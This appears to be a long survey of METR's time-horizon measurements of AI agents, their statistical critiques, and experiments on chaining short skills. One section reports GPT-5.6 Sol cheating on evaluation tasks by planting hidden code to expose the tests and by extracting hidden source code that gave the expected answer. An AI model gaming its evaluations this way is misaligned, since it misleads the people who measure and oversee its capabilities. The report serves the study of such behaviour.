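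For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original paper, the fit gave h = 59 minutes. The model's 80% horizon was about 15 minutes, and since an 80% chance means odds of four to one, the two figures imply that

(59/15)^β = 4, so β ≈ 1.01.

Because β is so close to 1, doubling the length of a task roughly halves the odds of success. The curve predicts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet will pass about 98% of runs on a one-minute task, 33% on a two-hour task and 11% on an eight-hour task.

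A 50% success rate at a given task length is mostly an average over tasks that a model can do and tasks that it can't. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose horizon was then estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. It passed about a third of them every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

### A doubling every seven months, or every four

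According to the current version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had one of about 110 minutes, roughly 3,300 times longer. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of all the horizons gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days, compared with 212 days in the paper's first version. Horizons measured at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter but doubled at about the same rate.

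In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15, and revised others that were confusing, badly scored or easy to cheat on. The number of tasks of eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured how long people took on only five of those and estimated the rest.

METR retested 14 models on the new suite. The doubling time for models released since 2023 was 131 days (107 to 161), compared with 165 on the old suite. Estimated horizons rose for recent models, including by 55% for GPT-5, but fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4, which made the trend steeper. METR thought the added tasks probably differed slightly in difficulty from the old ones. Since 2019, using old estimates for the earliest models, the doubling time was about 196 days on both suites.

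The table gives the January estimates, then the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 that *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported from METR's website.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
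| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

METR is more confident in the trend than in any one model's estimate, because the errors are correlated across models. If the suite happens to contain unusually easy four-hour tasks, every model's horizon will be too long, but the slope of the trend will hardly change. Differences between neighbouring models deserve little attention. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that only 14 tasks in the original suite took between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models made their progress in 2025.

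### The ceiling at 16 hours

METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than a model's 50% point to locate it. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and no task is longer than about 30 hours, so METR had little evidence for an upper limit on the estimate. In a progress report for February 2026, METR described even the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated".

Alexander Barry, working for METR, showed in March how much the estimate for Opus 4.6 depended on choices that had hardly mattered for weaker models. Excluding the roughly 15% of tasks that METR had made public lowered the model's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. A few RE-Bench problems accounted for most of this drop of almost five hours. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had passed 0% to 50% of its runs, and Opus 4.6 passed 86% to 100%. Anthropic said that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and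 Barry thought the scores were probably legitimate.

Barry also found that better results on easy tasks could shorten the horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on tasks of a few seconds, so occasional failures there flatten the fitted curve, which then falls to 50% at a longer task length. When he changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. METR had separately corrected a mistake in its fitting method that month, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

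In May 2026 METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* cautions against applying this figure to the model Anthropic announced in April, because METR had tested a version from February or March. The UK's AI Security Institute found a substantial gap between the early and launch versions on some cybersecurity tests. A prediction based on a separate capability index put the launch version's horizon at 40.3 hours, beyond what METR's tests could reliably measure. That November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) addressed the measurement of later models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

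### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheats

Cheating caused a different kind of failure when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had run on its standard harness. In some tasks, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that exposed the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

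| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

These point estimates range from about a day and a half of work to nearly seven weeks. The usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, is too harsh if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting the cheats as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most, and the upper end of the interval rose to more than five working years.

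METR didn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That trend began as a summary of measurements like the one that had failed here.

### Artificial tasks and few human testers

Nathan Witkin made the most sweeping attack on the graph in *Against the METR graph* (2026), arguing that the tasks are contrived and the human completion times worthless. No METR task involves other agents, few penalize a single mistake, and the environment rarely changes unless the model changes it. METR had scored the longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty, limited resources and real-time coordination. On the messier half, no model in the original paper succeeded more than 30% of the time, and Witkin thought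 this should have been the headline result.

METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than real work, but it found that models improved at a similar pace on the messier and less messy halves of its tasks. On tasks under an hour, success rates in both halves rose by about 40 percentage points between early 2023 and 2025. This evidence is useful but covers a narrow range. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 for messiness and none scored above 8, whereas METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

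Witkin's criticism of the human times was more damaging. He calculated that METR had times from only about three successful attempts per task, mostly by people its staff knew professionally. METR paid them by the hour, so slow work earned more, and only the fastest person on each task got a bonus for speed. They also lacked the background an employee would have. When METR compared contractors with its own engineers on problems in METR's code, the engineers were 5 to 18 times faster.

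Witkin received no comment from METR before publication, but METR's staff have addressed most of these points elsewhere. METR acknowledges that its human times are probably too long for an expert who knows the project, and compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's lead authors, wrote for METR in January 2026 that people overstate the precision of the horizons. He defended the slope, arguing that the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000 and that errors in the human times are small by comparison.

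Witkin replied that the errors may grow with task length. Experts might save little time on a one-minute task and a lot on a ten-hour one, in which case METR's times for long tasks are too high and it has overstated the speed of progress. By a rough calculation, if the times were ten times too high for the longest tasks and right for the shortest, the horizon would have grown 330-fold from GPT-2 to o3 instead of 3,300-fold, and the doubling time would be between nine and ten months instead of seven. Over the shorter period from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the same error would mean a doubling time of about 267 days instead of 131.

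A large error would therefore not eliminate the long-run growth, but it might eliminate the apparent acceleration since 2023. Kwa reported a similar worry from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, who noted that most of the longer tasks have no recorded human completion times. An error in the other direction makes progress look slower than it is. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer, so short tasks look longer than they are.

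Witkin was also right that METR's confidence intervals leave out uncertainty in the human times. Barry later estimated that 80% of single human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. The longest times in a noisy set are likely to be overestimates, so correcting for noise might lower the leading models' horizons by around 30%, though he couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

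Others defend the graph by citing METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which found similar exponential growth in other fields. Replying to readers on Transformer, the site that published his article, Witkin objected that many of those comparisons rely on guesses about how long tasks take humans and on benchmarks that AI companies train for. His case against the precise figures is strong, but he goes too far in saying that someone who already knew AI was getting better at software engineering should learn nothing more from the graph. It would take an implausibly large error to erase a 3,300-fold increase.

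### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems that October. METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. The two statisticians let the data decide, by replacing the logarithm of time with a flexible curve f:

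log-odds of success = α − β f(log t).

Here α is an AI system's ability, while β and f are the same for all systems. They required only that f never decrease as tasks get longer. Their main version also gave each task its own difficulty, since one task can be much harder than another of the same length.

The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and span the same distance on METR's graph. Nguyen and Fithian tested their curve by predicting results on families of tasks they had held back, and its average error was lower than the straight line's on all 12 of their measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons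 of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the revised horizons fell outside METR's confidence intervals.

METR had half expected this. In January, Kwa had recommended a flexible curve for anyone with enough tasks, and said METR had kept the simple formula partly because it had too few tasks. When Barry tried a separate flexible curve for each model, the curves predicted no better. Nguyen and Fithian got around the shortage of tasks by fitting one curve to all 26 systems together.

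When Nguyen and Fithian plotted ability α directly, after rescaling, the points almost coincided with METR's horizons. METR therefore seems to have tracked general ability on its suite fairly well, and the growth in that ability is real, but converting it into hours is doubtful. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason why the straight line should continue for tasks of weeks or months, since difficulty might level off there or climb steeply.

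### Short tasks first, for reasons the curve leaves open

On METR's tasks, models could complete shorter work before longer work. Models from before 2023 could do some tasks that required only a few words of output but failed every task longer than a minute, and each later generation could finish longer tasks. This supports the loose version of the claim about learning, which was never in much doubt.

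The stricter version is about delayed feedback, which METR hardly varied, since a program scores even the eight-hour tasks. The nearest evidence is METR's finding, from reading failed runs, that agents struggled in environments without clear feedback loops. Among tasks of the same length, each extra point of messiness also lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. But unclear feedback is only one part of messiness, and its effect can't be isolated in these data.

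Task length also predicts AI success much less well outside METR's suite. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, which Kwa attributed partly to poor perception. On a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success, and Kwa didn't know why. Nguyen and Fithian cite work by Mertens and colleagues in which the time a task takes a human was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of paid tasks.

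METR didn't break its long tasks into steps and test models on each one, so its results don't show whether a model that failed a whole task could do all the parts. The claim that skills combine needs that kind of evidence. METR's suite does contain both atomic actions and long projects, and success drops abruptly between them, at a task length of about one minute. That could mean that early models could do the single steps but couldn't join them. However, the short tasks are mostly multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank questions and the longer ones require a model to operate a computer, so the drop may reflect the change of format.

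The failures suggest that the models often lacked the ability to manage the work. Kwa and colleagues sorted 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's o1, released a year later, by cause. GPT-4 failed 12 times by repeating an action that didn't work, and o1 failed that way only twice. Half of o1's failures came from giving up or submitting an answer too early, though the tasks it failed were harder. Changing course after an error matters only in work with several steps, so a model is unlikely to learn it by practicing single steps.

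The graph doesn't record how the models learned to finish long tasks. One developer might train only on one-minute exercises and find that the skills combine by themselves, while another trains directly on eight-hour projects. If both models end up with a 12-hour horizon, they occupy the same point on the graph. The second route is plausible because, as Kwa notes, developers can use reinforcement learning on any task that a program can grade. To tell the two routes apart, an experimenter has to control what a model practises and then test it on longer tasks.

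## 2025 and 2026: why success falls as tasks get longer

If an AI agent has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work and the same chance on Tuesday, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both. The simplest explanation of why long tasks are harder is that they offer more chances to fail. It treats a task as a chain of steps, each of which the agent gets right with probability p, and assumes that a single mistake ruins the whole. The chance of finishing n steps is then p^n, and the longest chain that the agent can finish with probability s is

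n = ln s / ln p.

A model that is 99% accurate on each step fails half its runs by step 69. At 99.9% accuracy, that point moves to step 693. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used this calculation to argue that tests made of short questions can hide progress. A model that improves from 99% to 99.5% looks barely better on a one-step test, but the chain it can finish half the time doubles from 69 steps to 138. Time horizons can therefore keep doubling while the gains on each step shrink.

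The formula assumes that errors are independent, that the error rate never changes, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. The last assumption matters a great deal, because an agent that errs on 1% of steps but fixes nine in ten of its errors can work for about as long before failing as one that errs on 0.1% of steps and fixes none. Errors are easy to fix when the agent can run tests after every edit, but hard to fix when nothing reveals them until the project is over. The effective error rate on a long project therefore depends on feedback as well as on skill at each step.

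### Ord's half-life and the 80% horizon

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to METR's results. He proposed that each agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of a fatal failure in the next minute of a task (in human working time) is the same however far it has already got. Radioactive atoms behave in this way, and like them the agent has a half-life, h:

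chance of success = 2^(−t/h).

The half-life is the same thing as METR's 50% time horizon. Ord's curve has one parameter per agent, while METR's has two, and Ord judged that his fitted the data about as well. Unlike METR's curve, his also predicts that the 80% horizon should always be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.322, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, that gives 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which is within the margin of error.

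The prediction did worse on later models. The horizons below come from METR's data file, which the website Metavert tabulates in *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the hazard is constant | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 95 minutes | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 114 minutes | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 3.9 hours | 70 minutes |
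| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 124 minutes | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 110 minutes | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 5.6 hours | 3.1 hours |

All six models fall short, Claude Opus 4.6 by a factor of more than three. On a 3.9-hour task, METR's curve gives it a success rate of about 66%, while Ord's gives 80%. On a 24-hour task, METR's curve gives about 40% and Ord's gives 25%. The model succeeds less often on short tasks than a constant hazard implies, and more often on long ones.

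Some of the discrepancy comes from METR's method. METR reads the 80% horizon off the curve it has already fitted instead of measuring it separately, as a METR researcher explained in a reply to Moss's *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026). The researcher added that the figure was at first an afterthought. Occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alexander Barry counted Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as passes, and the model's 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

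Barry also tried a curve with the same slope for every model, which predicted held-out results better than any of his alternatives. His figures imply that Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 8.4 hours at 50% success and 1.6 hours at 80%. Ord's constant-hazard model would put the 80% horizon at 2.7 hours, so it is still off, but by a factor of 1.7 instead of 3.3.

### Falling hazards or a mixture of tasks

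One way to explain the remaining gap is that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Hamilton (2026) tested this with a Weibull curve, which statisticians use to study how long machines and patients survive:

chance of success = exp(−(t/s)^k).

Here s sets the time scale and k sets how the hazard changes over time. The hazard stays constant if k is 1, rises if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton found values of k below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. He suggested that someone who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later, and that AI agents show the same pattern more weakly.

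This persuaded Ord, who dropped the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). With k at 0.6, a 12-hour horizon at 50% implies about 1.8 hours at 80%, which is much closer to METR's 70 minutes. The data don't favour Hamilton's Weibull curve over METR's, though, since each fitted better for seven models. The choice makes little difference near 50%, but Ord noted that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long on the Weibull curve as on METR's. Nobody knows which estimate is right, and much useful work needs at least 99% reliability.

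The same curve could also arise from a mix of risky and safe tasks, which would be less encouraging. Suppose half of all tasks carry a constant 50% risk of failure per hour and the other half a constant 1% risk. The agent passes about 75% of one-hour tasks, 49% of five-hour tasks and 48% of six-hour tasks. The sixth hour seems to add almost no danger because the agent already fails nearly all the risky tasks by the fifth, so its successes come almost entirely from the safe ones. An analyst who fitted one curve to these results would conclude that the hazard falls sharply over time, even though the hazard within each task stays constant. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

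Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that more precise horizon curves can't show whether the hazard rises or falls within a task. Even a curve that appears to show a falling hazard is compatible with hazards that rise within every task. Running an agent on the same task repeatedly can help. If a task has a constant hazard, an agent is as likely to pass it twice as to pass a task twice as long once, since both involve surviving the same total number of minutes. This holds for both safe and risky tasks, so the comparison still works when they are mixed. If the hazard rises during a task, two passes are as likely as one pass on a task less than twice as long.

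When Zhao applied this test to METR's data, none of the main analyses gave clear evidence that hazards fall. The results pointed to a rising hazard for all five leading models in METR's older data, including o3 and GPT-5. In the newer data, nine of ten leading models showed the same pattern in the basic analysis, but none did when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

The test also relies on assumptions that can't be checked with these data, including that long tasks have the same mix of safe and risky work as short ones. Zhao adds that the hazard could appear to rise just because tasks get harder for AI faster than they get longer for people.

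The evidence that tasks differ is much firmer than the evidence about hazards. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian, who observed that an AI system's runs at a given task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases. If the runs were independent, the figure would be about 60%. Of 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 could solve 14 at least sometimes but only four reliably, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster's post from 2026. A 12-hour horizon therefore covers some day-long tasks that the model nearly always completes and others that it never completes.

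### Unclear goals and missing expertise

Some long tasks may be much harder than others because they leave more to judgement. A one-minute coding task may be a single function with an obvious right answer. An eight-hour task involves design choices, and a month's work may involve finding out what a client wants and writing code that other people can maintain. If poor judgement is the problem, agents should do much better on a long project with an exact specification than on a vague one of the same length.

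There is some evidence for this. Claude Opus 4.6 does better on very well-specified projects than its time horizon suggests, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when scoring covers the overall quality of the work instead of only what a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems in November 2026, and that its staff considered none of the tests useful.

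But the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which can be a short task. Poor judgement may therefore hurt short work too, and would then explain why success falls as tasks get longer only if longer tasks require more judgement. Programs score the tasks in METR's main suite, so poor judgement can lower the success rate there only when it leads to software that fails the tests.

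Agents may also fail long tasks because they lack expertise. Many of METR's long tasks are problems in cryptography or machine learning that require specialised knowledge. If missing expertise is the cause, an agent should fail repeatedly in particular subjects and succeed once someone supplies the missing knowledge. The unanimous runs are consistent with this explanation, but also with a persistent weakness in judgement. Leading models know a great deal about both fields, so missing expertise is probably a minor factor in METR's results. It could matter more in jobs that rely on knowledge nobody has written down.

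### Random failures

Repeated runs of the same task are a good test of whether agents fail at random. If an agent has a 50% chance of passing a task and its runs are independent, eight runs will all pass or all fail only once in 128 times. In practice, such unanimous results are far too common for random slips to be the main reason agents pass some long tasks and fail others.

Errors still account for part of the problem. Claude Opus 4.6 solved ten of those 19 day-long tasks on some runs but not reliably. The agent evidently has the skills these tasks need, and with a lower error rate it would solve them regularly.

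The error rate per minute of human work can't be the same for every kind of task, however, because METR's time horizons are far shorter for visual computer use than for software. A minute of clicking through an unfamiliar website must involve more chances to fail, or a higher chance of failing at each step, than a minute of programming. The n in the formula p^n is the number of steps an agent takes, and human time is only a rough guide to that number.

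### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

An agent may also make errors more often as a run goes on. Developers train models mostly on short attempts, so a very long run puts a model in conditions unlike its training. The model also reads its own earlier output, including its mistakes, and may make more mistakes as a result. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. If it occurs, accuracy on each step should fall during a run, and fall further when the earlier output contains more errors.

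They tested this with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired 100 five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn they supplied one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families and had 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

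All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a steady 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. The models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them, but they struggled when they had to do both and keep track of the total. This is a small but clear case of models having the atomic skills but being unable to combine them for long.

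To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They marked a turn as correct if the model added properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. When all the earlier answers were right, the smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, so the length of the conversation alone reduced their accuracy. Models with over 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, had largely overcome that problem, but even these models became less accurate as the researchers added errors. A plausible reason is that models have learned to continue the pattern of a text, and a list of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

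Reasoning models, which write out intermediate work before they answer, behaved differently. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. A simpler possible explanation is that the software removed their earlier reasoning from the record and they seldom looked back at their old answers. Sinha and colleagues got a similar benefit in a model without reasoning by showing it only the most recent turns. Telling models to recheck their earlier work helped less, because the checks filled the context window and introduced new arithmetic errors.

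Reasoning also let models do much more in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably add up more than six numbers from the dictionary without it. When models could reason, and the pass mark was 80% accuracy, GPT-5 managed 2,176 numbers, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would have been about 99.99% accurate per step and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 99.8%. That difference would barely show on a short test, but it makes GPT-5's chain 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

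Keeping a running total is very different from real work, where an agent can sometimes undo its mistakes. It is also unclear whether self-conditioning still limits the leading models. Self-conditioning would make the hazard rise during a task, and Zhao's results suggest that the hazard might rise. But o3 and GPT-5 are reasoning models, the kind that resisted self-conditioning in this experiment, so if their hazard does rise, the cause is probably something else.

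### Poor management of time and resources

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic work, using annotated records of failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They estimated that something like it occurred in 20% of failures on GAIA, which asks questions that require tools; 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop; and 48% on ALFWorld, a text-based world of household chores. In one example, an agent kept rewording a search and paging through irrelevant results.

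That agent might have been imitating its own mistakes, but it might equally have failed to recognize that it should stop and try something else. The researchers also counted runs in which agents misjudged their progress or made inefficient plans because of earlier errors. These records, and the repeated actions and early submissions in the failed runs that METR reviewed, therefore support poor management of long tasks as an explanation at least as strongly as they support self-conditioning.

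A function that takes one minute to write requires hardly any management of time or resources. An agent with eight hours to improve a machine-learning system has to decide how many experiments to run, when to drop a failing approach and how much time to keep for the final run. If agents fail because they make these decisions badly, then a clock, a budget and good notes should let them complete longer tasks without any change to the model, while leaving their results on short tasks much the same. The failed runs don't establish this, because nobody reran the same tasks with those aids.

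### Which failures better short skills would fix

Better short skills would be enough to deal with random failures, since every cut in the error rate lets a model complete more steps in a row. Much the same remedy works for missing expertise wherever developers can turn the knowledge into exercises with quick feedback. To the extent that these two explanations are right, they support the claim that long work is a combination of short skills.

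To overcome self-conditioning, a model must carry on correctly after a mistake, which practice on isolated steps doesn't teach. But it may not need long projects to learn this. The Qwen3 reasoning models coped with a hundred turns of wrong answers, and hiding old turns required no training, though it works only when the agent doesn't need the earlier record.

Management and taste fit the claim less well. An agent can't learn when to abandon a week-old plan from tasks that end in a minute. It might learn the general habit from hour-long tasks, which developers can still run many times, and then apply it to longer ones. Taste is harder to practise at any length because there is often no quick way to score it. An agent with poor judgement could become almost perfect at every checkable step and still build the wrong thing.

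Zhao proposes an experiment that would separate some of these causes. Researchers would cut the same task off at several lengths, run each version many times and plant errors in some runs. If agents fail more often on the longer versions even when no earlier errors are present, something other than their own past mistakes is making the work harder. If they fail mainly after a planted error, they need to learn how to recover.

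## 2025 and 2026: experiments on whether short skills combine into longer ones

In 2023 two research groups tested whether language models could combine skills they already had. In *Skill-Mix*, Yu and colleagues asked models to use several named skills in one short text, and GPT-4 had some success with as many as five. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri and colleagues found that accuracy on problems such as long multiplication fell steeply as the number of dependent steps grew. Models that write out their reasoning can now complete hundreds of simple steps, and researchers have turned to what a model must practise before it can combine its skills.

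Most of these experiments use small models and invented tasks so that researchers can control which skills a model learns separately and which it learns together. Commercial models are poorly suited to this because they were trained on so much text that nobody can list the skill combinations it included.

### Pairs of string functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a Llama model with 8 billion parameters 25 functions for altering a string of letters. One function removes repeated neighbouring letters, which turns "coffee" into "cofe". Another reverses the string, so applying both gives "efoc". The functions had names such as func_16, which gave the model no information about what they did.

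The researchers first showed the model each function's code and collected its correct worked answers. They then deleted the code from the questions and trained the model to reproduce the answers, so it had to remember what each function's name meant. Next, they used reinforcement learning on one group of functions, rewarding the model only for the right final string. They tested it on combinations of the other functions, which it couldn't have memorised.

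After practising on single functions, the model reached about 90% accuracy on them, but it stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on anything longer. If errors were independent, 90% accuracy on each function would give 81% on pairs. When the model practised on pairs instead, it reached 64% on new pairs. Its accuracy also rose from 5% to about 30% on chains of three functions and from 1% to about 15% on chains of four, though it had never practised on chains of either length.

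Practice on pairs also changed the model's mistakes. On chains of three, the model that had practised only single functions ignored the combination in more than half of its answers, for example by working through one function and stopping. In over a third, it made errors in how the functions fitted together. After practice on pairs, it no longer ignored the combination, and its most common mistake was getting an individual function wrong.

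Imitation worked much less well. When Yuan and colleagues trained the model to reproduce correct worked answers to pairs, it scored 15% on new pairs and never more than 2.6% on chains of three.

On chains of five functions, the model whose practice included pairs led the model without that practice by 4 percentage points with one try and by about 25 with 1,024. This is evidence against some researchers' argument that reinforcement learning teaches nothing new and only makes a model produce more reliably the answers it would have found anyway in enough attempts. If that were true, the model without the practice should have caught up when it got many tries.

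Practice in combining string functions also helped with a different task, Countdown, in which a player uses arithmetic on a set of numbers to reach a target. A model that knew the basics of Countdown solved 17% of three-number puzzles. With no further Countdown training, extra practice on single string functions raised this to 20%, and practice that included pairs raised it to 35%. A model that had practised the pairs but never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

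### Chains of grade-school problems

Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *H1*, built longer problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths questions, by inserting the answer to one question into the next. One of their chains has three parts:

1. Weng earns $12 an hour babysitting and works for 50 minutes. She earns 12 × 50/60 = $10.
2. Betty wants a wallet that costs ten times Weng's earnings, or $100. She has half the money, her parents give her $15, and her grandparents give her twice as much as her parents. She still needs 100 − 50 − 15 − 30 = $5.
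3. James writes a five-page letter (the 5 comes from Betty's answer) to each of two friends twice a week. In a year he writes 5 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 1,040 pages.

The model receives all three questions at once, and the grading program checks only the final answer, 1,040. If the model leaves out the grandparents' $30, it carries 35 forward, answers 7,280 and gets no reward, even though it did everything else correctly.

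This makes long chains hard to learn from. The starting model, Qwen-2.5-3B, solved 83% of single problems but only 3.6% of chains of five. The usual training method compares several attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. With 16 attempts per problem, every attempt would fail on 56% of the five-problem chains if all chains were equally hard.

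The researchers therefore trained the model in stages. It practised single problems for 200 training steps, then pairs, then chains of three, four and five, with each stage starting from the model produced by the previous one. Practice on chains of up to four raised its accuracy on chains of five to 9.2%, before it had practised any chains of that length. By the same calculation, all 16 attempts would now fail on only 21% of the five-problem chains.

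The table shows accuracy by chain length. The alternatives to staged training used the same amount of computation.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 35% | 20% | 6.7% | 3.6% | 0% |
| Single problems only | 87% | 37% | 21% | 6.7% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Random mixture of lengths 1 to 5 | 83% | 13% | 2% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Chains of five only | 83% | 43% | 20% | 3.2% | 1.5% | 0% |
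| Stages, from 1 to 5 | 86% | 59% | 36% | 19% | 9.8% | 2.2% |

The result for the mixture may be specific to this experiment. Training on the mixture left the model much worse on pairs than no training at all, but Yuan and colleagues saw no such drop when they mixed single functions with pairs.

Accuracy on single problems barely changed during the staged training, so better arithmetic can't explain most of the gains. If errors were independent, the model would have solved 69% of pairs before training and 74% afterwards. It actually achieved about half of the predicted rate before training and about four fifths afterwards. Motwani and colleagues conclude that long chains require skills that single problems don't, such as keeping track of intermediate values. Some of the shortfall may arise because an inserted number can make the next question harder than the original.

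They also proved that, for an idealised learner, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with chain length if training starts at full length, but only polynomially if training lengthens the chain in stages. If a model has a 50% chance of getting each new step right, it completes a ten-step chain in only one of 1,024 attempts on average. If it has nearly mastered the first nine steps before it tries the tenth, it succeeds almost half the time. The proof assumes that the model masters each length before moving on and doesn't forget it. The real model was far from mastery and still failed nine in ten five-step chains.

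The staged training helped with some unrelated problems. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard high-school mathematics competition, rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after ordinary training on single GSM8K problems. Accuracy rose from 23% to 47% in propositional logic but fell from 3.7% to 2.6% in geometry. The researchers also found that they could use fewer long examples and more short ones with little loss of accuracy if they used more computation for training. That would matter for real projects, where long examples cost more than short ones.

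### Learning the parts first

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, asked whether a model must learn the parts separately first or can learn the combined task directly. They invented thousands of biographies. The model had to recall some facts from training and read others in the question. For example, to name the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's chief editor, it might read who the editor is and then have to remember who the partner is.

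The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to imitate worked answers to these combined questions. It scored 90% on familiar sequences of relations, such as "business partner, then occupation", 76% on new sequences of familiar relations, and only 18% (8% in the paper's appendix) on questions involving a relation absent from its practice questions. A model that had learned recall and reading separately scored 35%, 28% and 24% on the same three types of question, so its skills didn't combine well by themselves either.

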